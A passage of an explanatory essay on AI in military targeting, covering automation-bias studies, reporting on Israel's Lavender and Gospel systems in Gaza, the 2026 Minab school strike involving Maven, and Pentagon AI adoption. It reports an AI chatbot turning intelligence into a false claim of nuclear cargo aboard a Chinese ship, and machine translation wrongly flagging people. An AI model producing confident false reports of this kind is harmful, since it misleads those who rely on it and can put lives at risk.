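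The Air Force responded by forbidding Patriot units to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. This made another shootdown less likely, but ballistic missiles can arrive too quickly for a crew to ask first. The Army also added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. A decade later the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, still found the training inadequate for complex engagements, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that the same sort of error still occurred in tests. In December 2024 a US Navy ship also shot down an American jet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems*, although that alone doesn't show that automation was to blame.

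### What helps reviewers

Teaching people about automation bias can reduce errors of commission. In another simulator experiment, Skitka taught some of 144 students about the bias, told others that they must verify the aid's instructions, and told the rest only that they could verify them. The students who learned about the bias followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those told they must verify and 3.84 for those told they could. None of the training reduced errors of omission, and showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction didn't reduce either type of error.

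Making people answerable for their decisions has had mixed results. Mosier and colleagues told pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people.

Reviewers may also do better if they know how far to trust a system. The West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when told that it was still being tested. For the matched public, the rates were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets took the information into account, but this doesn't show that it improved their decisions, because the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. A displayed confidence score helps only if it is accurate.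 The Air Force's experimental target-recognition program reported 90% confidence when it was right perhaps 25% of the time, so its score would have misled anyone who relied on it.

Uncertainty can also disappear as a report moves up the chain of command. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain the uncertainty in their data. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data came from, as may have happened with the false report about a Chinese ship. But Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too hard to follow. They say designs that prompt users to verify the output independently work better.

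A second reviewer halves the remaining errors in the invented example, but only because the two reviewers make independent mistakes. In Skitka's experiment with 144 students, pairs made as many errors as people working alone. The co-pilot in each pair watched the same screen as the pilot and also had multiplication problems to solve, so was hardly an independent check. A better test would give the second reviewer different evidence and hide the software's recommendation until they had reached a judgement. If both reviewers rely on the same outdated record of a building, the second will probably approve the strike too.

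## What did the reporting on target selection in Gaza show?

Israeli intelligence officers told reporters anonymously that the Israeli military used software to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected fighters. They said the military expected about one in ten to be a mistake, and that officers checked many of the names for only seconds. The military denies much of this. If the officers are right, their accounts are strong evidence that human review can become a formality. They are weaker evidence that software errors caused most of the civilian deaths, because the military had also chosen to bomb junior fighters at home and to accept many civilian deaths in each strike.

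Much of what outsiders know comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Both cover the first months of the war that began after Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023.

### The Gospel

In +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community described a system called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew). It processes surveillance data and recommends buildings to attack, including the homes of suspected members of Hamas and of Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Earlier that year, Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, had said that staff once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that an AI system activated in 2021 produced 100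 a day.

The pace of attacks also rose, to about 430 targets a day in the first 35 days of the war (15,000 in total), compared with about 136 a day in Israel's 2021 operation and just over 100 a day in 2014. Sources said the air force ran out of worthwhile targets in those earlier operations. One person who worked in the military's new target centre said staff were judged by how many targets they generated. A former intelligence officer said someone looked at each target before an attack but didn't need to spend long on it.

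The investigation's gravest claims concern what commanders intended, and it contains little about mistakes by the Gospel. "Everything is intentional," one source said. Of the 2,687 targets that Israel bombed in the first five days, 1,329 (49%) were "power targets", a category that includes high-rises and public buildings. Sources who had worked on such strikes said the main purpose was to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas. Five sources said the file on a private home listed how many civilians an attack would probably kill.

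### Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) appeared the following April and draws on accounts from six intelligence officers who served in the war and used AI to find targets. Lavender is a model trained on data about known Hamas and Islamic Jihad members. It scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target.

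The characteristics that raise a person's score are secret. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, gave examples for a similar "target machine", including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

The officers said that in earlier wars, the military bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and staff investigated each one at length. After 7 October, it decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing at home. The list of targets grew from a few dozen people to tens of thousands, far too many for staff to research individually. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people.

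About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and judged that it had identified 90% of them correctly. Commanders then let officers adopt its lists without examining the reasons for a score or the underlying intelligence. A senior officer, identified only as B., said he "had zero added value as a human" and spent about 20 seconds on each person, to make sure that the target was a man. The military wings have no women, so a woman's name or voice indicated a mistake. If Lavender had marked a civilian man, this check would not reveal it.

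This differs from the automation bias in the simulator experiments, where people were free to consult the gauges and often didn't. By these accounts, the officers' superiors had told them they didn't need to look. But B. said that staff made fuller checks at first and dropped them once Lavender seemed to be right most of the time. Trust in the machine therefore shaped the rule that took away the reviewer's chance to find errors.

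Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked thousands of marked people at once and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family home. The military often bombed the house at night. Sometimes the target had left by then. In one case that a source described to +972 Magazine, the target was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved elsewhere by the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were inside. Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a home when the intended target was not there.

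The officers said the military allowed a fixed number of civilian deaths for each junior suspect, which one source put at up to 15 and another at up to 20. B. said the limit fell to five after the first week and later rose again. The military accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for some senior commanders. Three sources said it used only unguided bombs against the junior suspects, to save expensive ones, and that the unguided bombs usually destroyed the whole house.

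The dates the officers gave are hard to reconcile. Approval to adopt Lavender's lists reportedly came about two weeks into the war, and one source said that everyone Lavender marked entered the tracking programs a few weeks later. Another said that the mass bombing of junior suspects stopped after only a week or two, mainly to save bombs. If he is right, much of that bombing may have come before the approval, so it is unclear how many strikes followed a 20-second check.

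### What a 10% error rate means

A 10% error rate on a list of 37,000 would be 3,700 people. Staff sampled people whom Lavender had already marked, so the 90% estimates the share of marked people who were marked correctly, and it already reflects how rare fighters are. The small sample adds some uncertainty. If staff checked 300 people and found 30 mistakes, the true error rate at the time was probably between 7% and 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people on the list.

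The true number could be well above that range. The error rate depends on the threshold, because lowering it adds people whom the software rates as less likely to be fighters. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores. Suppose the check covered a list of 20,000 people with 10% errors, and a lower threshold added 17,000 people with 30% errors. The full list would then contain 7,100 mistakes, or 19%.

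The result also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. According to the article, they checked the sample for "affiliation with Hamas", which is broader than membership of its military wing. A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said they trained it partly on employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry and on civil defence workers. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result.

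Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, according to the November 2023 investigation. Even if Lavender had marked all of them, at least 7,000 of the 37,000 people it marked (19%) would not have belonged to Hamas. Some of those were presumably members of Islamic Jihad, whom Lavender was also meant to identify, and the estimate may have been low. But this rough comparison suggests that a 10% error rate is optimistic for the list at its longest.

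Conditions in Gaza also changed after Lavender's developers trained it. By late November 2023 the war had displaced 1.7 million people. If Lavender treated frequent moves or new phones as suspicious, as the Unit 8200 commander's book recommended, the war gave civilians those characteristics too. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. A check on whether the named man belonged to Hamas could miss that someone else now had his phone.

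The military had little chance to correct the estimate. In earlier wars, intelligence staff investigated who had died in such strikes. Sources told +972 Magazine that, to save time, the military dropped this step for junior suspects marked with AI, and that it often didn't know whether it had killed the man it had targeted.

All these figures count people wrongly marked. There is no public count of how many of them the military attacked, so the figures don't show that Lavender killed 3,700 people in error.

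Human Rights Watch (2024) criticises the method as well as the data. It draws on a February 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of AI described a tool for finding "new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a closely related system. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which some people in the training data are labelled as militants, many others are unlabelled, and nobody is labelled as a civilian. When an unlabelled person resembles a militant, the training data can't show whether he is an undiscovered fighter or a civilian with a similar life.

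Human Rights Watch is too dismissive when it concludes that the process relies heavily on "unsubstantiated guesswork". A developer can measure how well such a model works by investigating a random sample of the people it selects, as the Israeli military reportedly did. But the accuracy of that measurement depends on the quality of the investigation, because investigators who rely on the same evidence as the model tend to repeat its mistakes.

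### Counting the civilians in a house

The military also used software to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. According to the officers, it took the number of people who lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had apparently left. If half the neighbourhood had left, the software counted five people in a house that had ten residents before the war. In earlier operations, staff had watched houses to check the estimates, but now they skipped this to save time. One source said that the model "was not connected to reality" and recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

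An average of this kind is especially misleading when combined with "Where's Daddy?". Families tend to leave or stay together, so in a half-empty neighbourhood, a house with ten residents will often contain ten people or none, and hardly ever five. The military bombed when it believed that the target was home, which made it more likely that his family was too. The software would therefore tend to underestimate deaths in the houses that the military attacked, even if its figure for the neighbourhood was right. When the limit was five, an estimate of five would have allowed a strike that killed ten.

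The inputs may have been poor too. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had apparently published by accident in the source code of its evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and included population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch couldn't confirm what the military used the data for, but it resembled reporters' descriptions of a system for tracking evacuation. That system located people partly by which cell towers their phones could reach, a method too imprecise to establish who is in a given building. Power cuts and damaged phone networks made the method less accurate, and a civilian whose phone had no charge might not be counted.

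### American models in Israeli intelligence

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that Israeli intelligence was also using commercial AI from American companies. Its reporters reviewed internal company data and interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army, including three reserve intelligence officers, and 14 current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. By March 2024 the military was using almost 200 times as much AI from Microsoft and OpenAI as it had before the week leading up to the October attack.

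An intelligence officer said that the military used Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe, translate and search intercepted calls and messages. Staff could then cross-check the results with Israel's own targeting systems. As far as the reporting shows, the American models helped to prepare the evidence about a person, while Lavender produced the score. The company data showed heavy use of OpenAI models, but not which ones. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its transcription and translation model, can invent words that nobody spoke, but the reporters didn't establish that Israel used Whisper or that invented words affected the choice of a target.

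They did learn of specific errors. In Arabic, the word for the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade is also the word for "payment". In one case, translation software chose the wrong meaning, and the person checking the translation initially missed it. An intelligence officer who happened to be there caught the mistake. Otherwise, he said, people could have ended up on target lists when they were talking about payments. He had seen other targeting mistakes based on bad machine translation from Arabic into Hebrew.

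The same officer caught another mistake when he found that the only incriminating item in several people's files was a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic. It was an exam list with the names of at least 1,000 students, whom the system had treated as potential militants.

Later retellings have described these near misses as deaths. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US Tech-Enabled AI Errors Lead to Wrongful Killings in Gaza and Lebanon* (2025) attributes civilian casualties to the errors and includes the students among the victims. The Associated Press reported no strike resulting from the mistranslated word or the exam list. Both cases show that a knowledgeable person can stop an error that others have missed, but one of the corrections worryingly depended on who was in the room.

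The investigation also describes a strike in November 2023, when an Israeli aircraft bombed a car in southern Lebanon and killed three girls and their grandmother. A source with knowledge of the strike confirmed it was a mistake. An Israeli intelligence officer thought AI had probably pinpointed a house, which the car later left, but said the error could have happened at any stage. The military denied using AI in the strike itself and wouldn't say whether AI had helped select the target. Sources said errors are extremely hard to attribute to AI when staff combine it with so many other kinds of intelligence.

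Microsoft later confirmed that it had supplied AI to the Israeli military for the war, but denied that anyone had used it to harm people in Gaza. The company reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to investigate further, according to The Boston Globe's *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*.

Israel has also built its own language model. A joint investigation by the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call, summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, found that Unit 8200 had trained it on large volumes of intercepted calls and texts to understand spoken Arabic. Training on everyday speech might reduce errors like the one about the grenade launcher. OpenAI had declined a request to run ChatGPT on the military's secure systems. The military wouldn't answer questions about its model.

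### The Israeli military's replies

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) gave their fullest answer in a statement to the Guardian, which the IDF also published. It contradicts the officers on most points:

| Question | +972 Magazine's sources | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | Software that scores people by how likely they are to be militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence sources |
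| What does it mean if a name appears? | Officers treated it almost as an order | The person isn't a confirmed operative whom the military may attack |
| Who checks the target? | An officer, for about 20 seconds | An analyst, who must verify independently that the target is lawful |
| How many civilian deaths are acceptable? | A fixed number for each junior suspect | Commanders assess each strike individually |
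| Which bombs does the military use? | Unguided bombs for junior suspects | Precision-guided bombs in the clear majority of cases |

The military added that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It said it doesn't carry out a strike when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, that it chooses weapons with nearby civilians in mind, and that it investigates exceptional incidents. It defended unguided bombs as standard in developed militaries and said aircraft systems calculate where to release them for high precision. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It accused Hamas of using civilians as human shields by placing fighters and equipment in homes, hospitals and schools. The version of the statement in The Guardian's *Israel Defence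 Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) opens by calling some of the claims "baseless in fact".

The military told the Associated Press that its AI tools produce targets faster without losing accuracy and have often reduced civilian casualties. It also said that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call used to identify a target. An intelligence official said in a story carried by the NZ Herald that an officer must sign off on every recommendation.

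Some of the military's statements can be true even if the officers' accounts are too, because the military mostly described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did. For example, an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name has still signed off on it. The military's denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to accept. It conflicts with the Unit 8200 presentation, and an officer who had used Lavender told the Associated Press that the system ranked people from 0 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants.

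No outsider has been able to check the most important claims. The scoring rules, the thresholds, the sample behind the 10% figure, the records of how long officers spent on each target and the number of strikes that began with a name from Lavender all remain secret. +972 Magazine shared its material with the Guardian, according to Fortune (2024), but that didn't add independent witnesses. Human Rights Watch couldn't document when or where the military used the tools, and the military didn't answer the detailed questions that Human Rights Watch sent in May 2024.

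Noah Sylvia, an analyst at RUSI, changed his assessment as more reporting came out. In RUSI's *Gaza civilian deaths test Israel's AI precision claims* (2024), which predates the Lavender investigation, he thought it unlikely that Israel was using such an autonomous system and expected people to check every output. After Lavender became public, he wrote in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that it had challenged many assumptions, though the facts remained contentious. He found it plausible that reviews were hurried because there were so many strikes. Sylvia (2025) notes that the military has still not given outsiders access to its systems.

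### Machine error or permissive policy?

Even if the officers' accounts are accurate, software errors may explain only a small part of the death toll. Suppose the military bombs 1,000 houses, each containing a marked man and ten civilians, a ratio that one officer used as an example. Suppose also that Lavender is wrong about 10% of the men and that everyone in the houses dies. The strikes would kill 900 fighters and 10,100 civilians. A perfect scoring system would have prevented 100 of the strikes and saved 1,100 of those civilians, or about 11%. The other 9,000 lived with men whom Lavender had identified correctly. The error rate would have to reach about 48% for mistaken identity to cause most of the civilian deaths.

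For the same reason, a high share of civilians among the dead doesn't show that the software failed. By late November 2023, authorities in Gaza had reported about 14,800 deaths, and the Israeli military estimated that it had killed 1,000 to 3,000 fighters, or 7% to 20% of that total. In the example, fighters would be 9% of the dead even if Lavender never made a mistake.

Several analysts therefore blame people. Sylvia argues that Israel used AI to target faster and more widely when it could have used it to target more accurately, and that human choices alone are to blame for the failures. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch told +972 Magazine, in *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, that the technology is problematic, but that how the military uses it is a matter of "human decisions". Yuval Abraham, the journalist behind the Lavender investigation, told Democracy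 Now! that families died because of the targeting systems combined with an "extremely permissive" bombing policy.

"Solely" is too strong, because some of the reported errors changed who died. If software counted five people in a house that held 20, a commander who obeyed a limit of five would have approved a strike that the limit should have prevented. A late alert could lead to the destruction of a house after the target had left. Commanders gave up closer review because the accuracy check had produced a favourable result. An analyst quoted in the NZ Herald blamed a combination of looser limits on civilian deaths, faster targeting and doubts about accuracy.

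The tools also have defenders. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who describe Lavender and the Gospel as only "a very preliminary" part of targeting, with more careful work to follow. If so, a software error needn't lead to a strike. But Mimran, a former legal officer in the Israeli military, also told the Associated Press that some people might be afraid to go against the machine and turn out to be wrong. B. defended Lavender by saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Human analysts in that state might have made worse target lists, though the lists would have been much shorter.

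Mimran said that approving one airstrike used to take up to 20 people for a day or more. At 20 person-days per strike, 37,000 strikes would need 740,000 person-days. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. The comparison is rough, because the older process covered far more than the target's identity, but without automation the military could hardly have pursued so many junior suspects. A ban on tools like Lavender might therefore have saved many lives, even if policy caused most of the deaths. This argument is about speed and scale, so it would apply equally to a tool that made no mistakes.

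## What part did AI play in the errors of the 2026 Iran war?

Reporters have linked AI to two American mistakes in the 2026 war with Iran. On 28 February, the first day of the war, a US strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed at least 157 people, most of them children. The underlying error was an outdated record that AI didn't create, though some officers reportedly put too much trust in the software that passed it on. AI made a clearer error that spring, when a chatbot misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship. US forces prepared to board the ship as a result, but people caught the error in time.

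### The strike on the school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school shared a walled compound with a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. According to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, the building had belonged to the base until it became a school more than a decade ago. Some pupils were children of Guard officers, and others came from local families. On the morning of the strike, staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to collect their children. Some children were still waiting when munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound.

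Most counts of the dead run from 157 to 168. The Associated Press reports that Airwars has identified 157 people by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. In October Airwars (2026) still gave 157 as the minimum, with at least 95 wounded. A UN fact-finding mission also counted 157 dead and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian authorities say 168 people died. Some reports give 168 as the number of children alone, which is almost certainly a mistake. According to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), the authorities' breakdown listed 120 children, 66 boys and 54 girls.

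*US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, by Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues, reports that a preliminary military inquiry had found by 11 March that an American Tomahawk missile hit the school because of a targeting mistake. The United States hasn't formally accepted responsibility, and President Trump has said, "I don't think it was us."

### How the school stayed on the target list

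The compound was probably on a target list that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has built over decades. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, written for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) explains that military lawyers examine this list and officers recheck the targets a day or two before a strike. They would have removed the building if anyone had identified it as a school.

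The official target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, writes that an analyst noticed changes at the school site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which still classified it as part of a naval facility. A US official gave the Associated Press a similar account. The Pentagon plans to replace the database with a more automated one, but is years behind schedule.

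The New York Times reported that the military had used seven-year-old images of the site, but their age can't be the whole explanation. If the building became a school more than a decade ago, images from 2019 should already have shown the new walls and separate entrance that Albergotti mentions. To notice the change, however, someone would have had to compare those images with older ones.

Officers used the records through the Maven Smart System. According to the Arms Control Association, it lets an officer call up a list of targets of one type, such as missile batteries, rank them by importance, and choose a unit and a weapon for each by clicking on a screen. Anthropic's Claude scanned and summarised documents within Maven. The Decoder reports that the combined system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Bloomberg later reported that the school site was among those Maven recommended.

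The meaning of "recommended" here isn't public. If the compound was already on Central Command's list, Maven may only have sorted and ranked existing targets, without assessing what the building was. In that case, figures for Maven's accuracy at recognising objects in images, such as the 60% that Air Force Times cites, have little bearing on the strike.

### Who or what got the blame

Five news organisations have published explanations, based largely on anonymous sources. CNN's appears in an article by Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, from July. In order of publication, the explanations are:

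| Account | What went wrong | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 11 March | Human error in wartime | Officials thought new technology an unlikely cause |
| Semafor, 18 March | Analysts overlooked changes in satellite images and public information about the school | None, and AI would have been unlikely to make this error |
| Los Angeles Times | The analyst's note never reached the target database | AI suggested targets quickly while the databases behind it were old |
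| CNN, July | Senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence was badly out of date | Not discussed |
| Bloomberg, September | Records were old, and civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site | Maven recommended the site, and some staff trusted it too much |

All five are compatible with an outdated record. They differ over why nobody caught the error in time, and several of their answers may be true. Bloomberg's sources had taken part in the internal review. Semafor's were former officers and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign, and much of what they described was the normal process. So Bloomberg's account probably deserves more weight on what happened inside Central Command. The Los Angeles Times report may not be independent of Bloomberg's, because the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the target database, gave its response to Bloomberg.

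Albergotti is right that software could have found the school. An internet search might have been enough, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. But Maven already contained a language model that could read such material. If Bloomberg is right, Maven recommended the site anyway, and the army apparently hadn't set the model up to check for this kind of information.

CNN's account is the hardest to reconcile with automation bias. Its sources said that the databases carried warnings about old intelligence, and that commanders disregarded them for "expediency" in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. On this account, people overrode a warning rather than deferring to a machine. Automation bias could also have played a part if more junior staff saw the site among Maven's recommendations and assumed that someone had dealt with the warnings.

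The rush was partly a choice, since the United States and Israel decided when the war would start. About 42 people could spend half an hour on each of 1,000 targets in one 12-hour shift. The military has an optional procedure, target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command did it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

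### Cuts to civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon had lost most of the staff who looked for civilians near its targets. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had ordered it to create in 2022, went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to The Intercept (2026). The Pentagon also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Wes Bryant, who worked at the centre, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating "no-strike lists", which record protected sites such as schools and hospitals. The Intercept reported in May that the Pentagon's watchdog had later warned that the department might not be complying with its civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires.

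The cuts can't explain why the database was wrong. The building became a school years before the centre existed, and the analyst wrote the note about three years before Congress ordered the centre's creation. Bryant said that even while he worked there, people knew the no-strike list was out of date. A fully staffed centre might still have missed one building among 1,000. The centre's absence matters more for the last check, because the target developers saw a record of a military site and had little reason to look for a school.

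### What the Pentagon has not published

After a strike, the US military normally assesses the damage in three stages. In this case, the first two took about a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant images and other intelligence. As of early July nobody had ordered the third stage, and Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation, led by someone outside Central Command, was meant to replace it.

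The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. The same official blamed the delay that followed on the need to examine failures that went back years. In October Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections on 3 November, and by 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a release date. The military moved much faster after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, accepting responsibility and giving details in less than a month.

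Until the findings come out, outsiders can't tell whether Maven displayed the warnings about old intelligence, how long anyone looked at the target, or who approved it. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision with help from AI. He is probably right, but it is still unclear how much that person checked.

### Central Command's changes

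Central Command responded to the strike partly by using more AI. It worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more public information to the process and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

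The value of these changes depends on what officers do with the alerts. Suppose that five of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian sites, and that the new check flags four of them along with 5% of the genuine military targets. Officers would receive about 54 alerts, 50 of them false. Examining 54 sites closely is far easier than examining 1,000, so the check would be well worth having. But officers in a hurry would soon learn that most alerts are false, and the check would miss the fifth civilian site. If CNN's sources are right, commanders had already ignored one set of warnings.

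Maven also can't correct the official databases, so an error it flags can return in the next list unless a person fixes the original entry. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old intelligence will lead to deadly mistakes.

### Could Minab have happened without AI?

The error at Minab gives little support to premise 1 of the unreliability argument, that AI systems make errors which their makers and users can't predict well. It could have happened without any AI model malfunctioning, and it was easy to predict because auditors had criticised the military's target-data systems in 2020, staff knew that the no-strike list was out of date, and the databases reportedly contained warnings.

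This case supports premise 2, that the people reviewing a system's output don't reliably catch its errors. The building passed several reviews as a target, and Bloomberg's sources say overconfidence in Maven was part of the reason, though they don't say how large a part. A reviewer who saw only the old record would probably have approved the target whether it came from Maven or from a colleague.

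The same thing has happened without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that his agency had mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav arms agency, and that military databases still placed it at its old address. According to The Decoder, American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

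Maven increased the scale of targeting. Bloomberg reported that it cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and the White House said that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, about 340 a day. Approving more targets means more strikes based on outdated entries. But the school might still have been hit in a slower campaign, because a Guard naval base about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz could easily have been on a much shorter list.

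It is also unclear how many similar errors there were. After the New York Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare institutions, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that 38 of the 39 cases, all but Minab, had no connection to American munitions. If he is right, errors involving such sites were very rare across 13,000 targets. But Airwars notes that in at least one of the 38 cases, every source that named an attacker blamed the United States and Israel.

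### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an American intelligence report falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with the episode.

According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the mistake began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo as nuclear. The analyst then used AI again to turn this output into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Commanders treated the report as accurate.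 Armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely, found the error and stopped the operation.

CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the ship's destination is also unknown. Nobody has publicly identified the chatbot, so we can't tell whether it was a current model or an old one. Nobody has explained what made the officials look again, either. The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN's questions.

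The episode fits premise 1 much better than Minab does, because here the AI itself produced the false claim. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls it a hallucination. It may have been, but the chatbot could instead have drawn a bad inference from an ambiguous entry, since many parts used in nuclear programmes also have ordinary industrial uses. The difference matters because a check against the manifest would expose an invented item more easily than a bad inference from a real one.

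The evidence for premise 2 is mixed. The analyst and the commanders who first acted on the report missed the error, but the later review caught it. That review took place under favourable conditions. Boarding a Chinese ship is rare and conspicuous, so senior people have good reason to reread the intelligence first. One building on a list of 1,000 gets far less attention. CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before, and that the armed forces have no common standard for checking AI-generated information. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

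One of CNN's sources said the false report "almost started a war". The incident partly supports premise 3, that such errors can escalate a conflict. A boarding would very likely have caused a serious dispute with China, but we can only guess whether China would have responded with force.

American intelligence has made almost the same mistake without a chatbot. In 1993 it wrongly reported that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed the Yinhe for weeks, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such cargo. An analyst in 2026 could also have misread a manifest without AI.

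The second use of AI has less of a parallel in the older case. An analyst who writes up a claim by hand has to go back over the evidence, and may notice that the claim doesn't hold up. Readers can also judge the analysis partly by how coherent the report is. A chatbot can produce a report in the standard format in seconds, whether or not anyone has checked the evidence, and the commanders who received this one saw no sign that nobody had checked it.

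## Why do critics oppose general-purpose AI models in defence and intelligence?

Critics argue that nobody can show a general-purpose model to be safe enough for military work without defining what it will be used for. Engineers can test a car's brakes at the speeds and on the kinds of roads where it will be driven. A language model may translate a phone call and later help plan an attack, and a good result on one task is poor evidence about the other. The critics also warn that commercial training data can expose military systems to sabotage and carry personal information into them. Their arguments make a strong case against using these models in targeting without testing them for each job, but a weaker case against general-purpose models in particular, because purpose-built software has failed in many of the same ways.

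### Adoption since 2025

In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, and others with Google and Anthropic (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That December it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff commercial AI models for unclassified work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had 80,000 AI users when the platform launched and 1.5 million by June 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026). In September the platform had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026). Staff could at first use only Google's Gemini, but the platform added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August (Vincent, 2026).

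In January the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, adopted a new AI strategy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used it to order officials to make new models available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". One project is to build AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth also told staff to eliminate "blockers" to activities including testing and certification, though it is unclear whether he meant obstacles to testing or testing itself. He set up a board that can waive any requirement not written into law.

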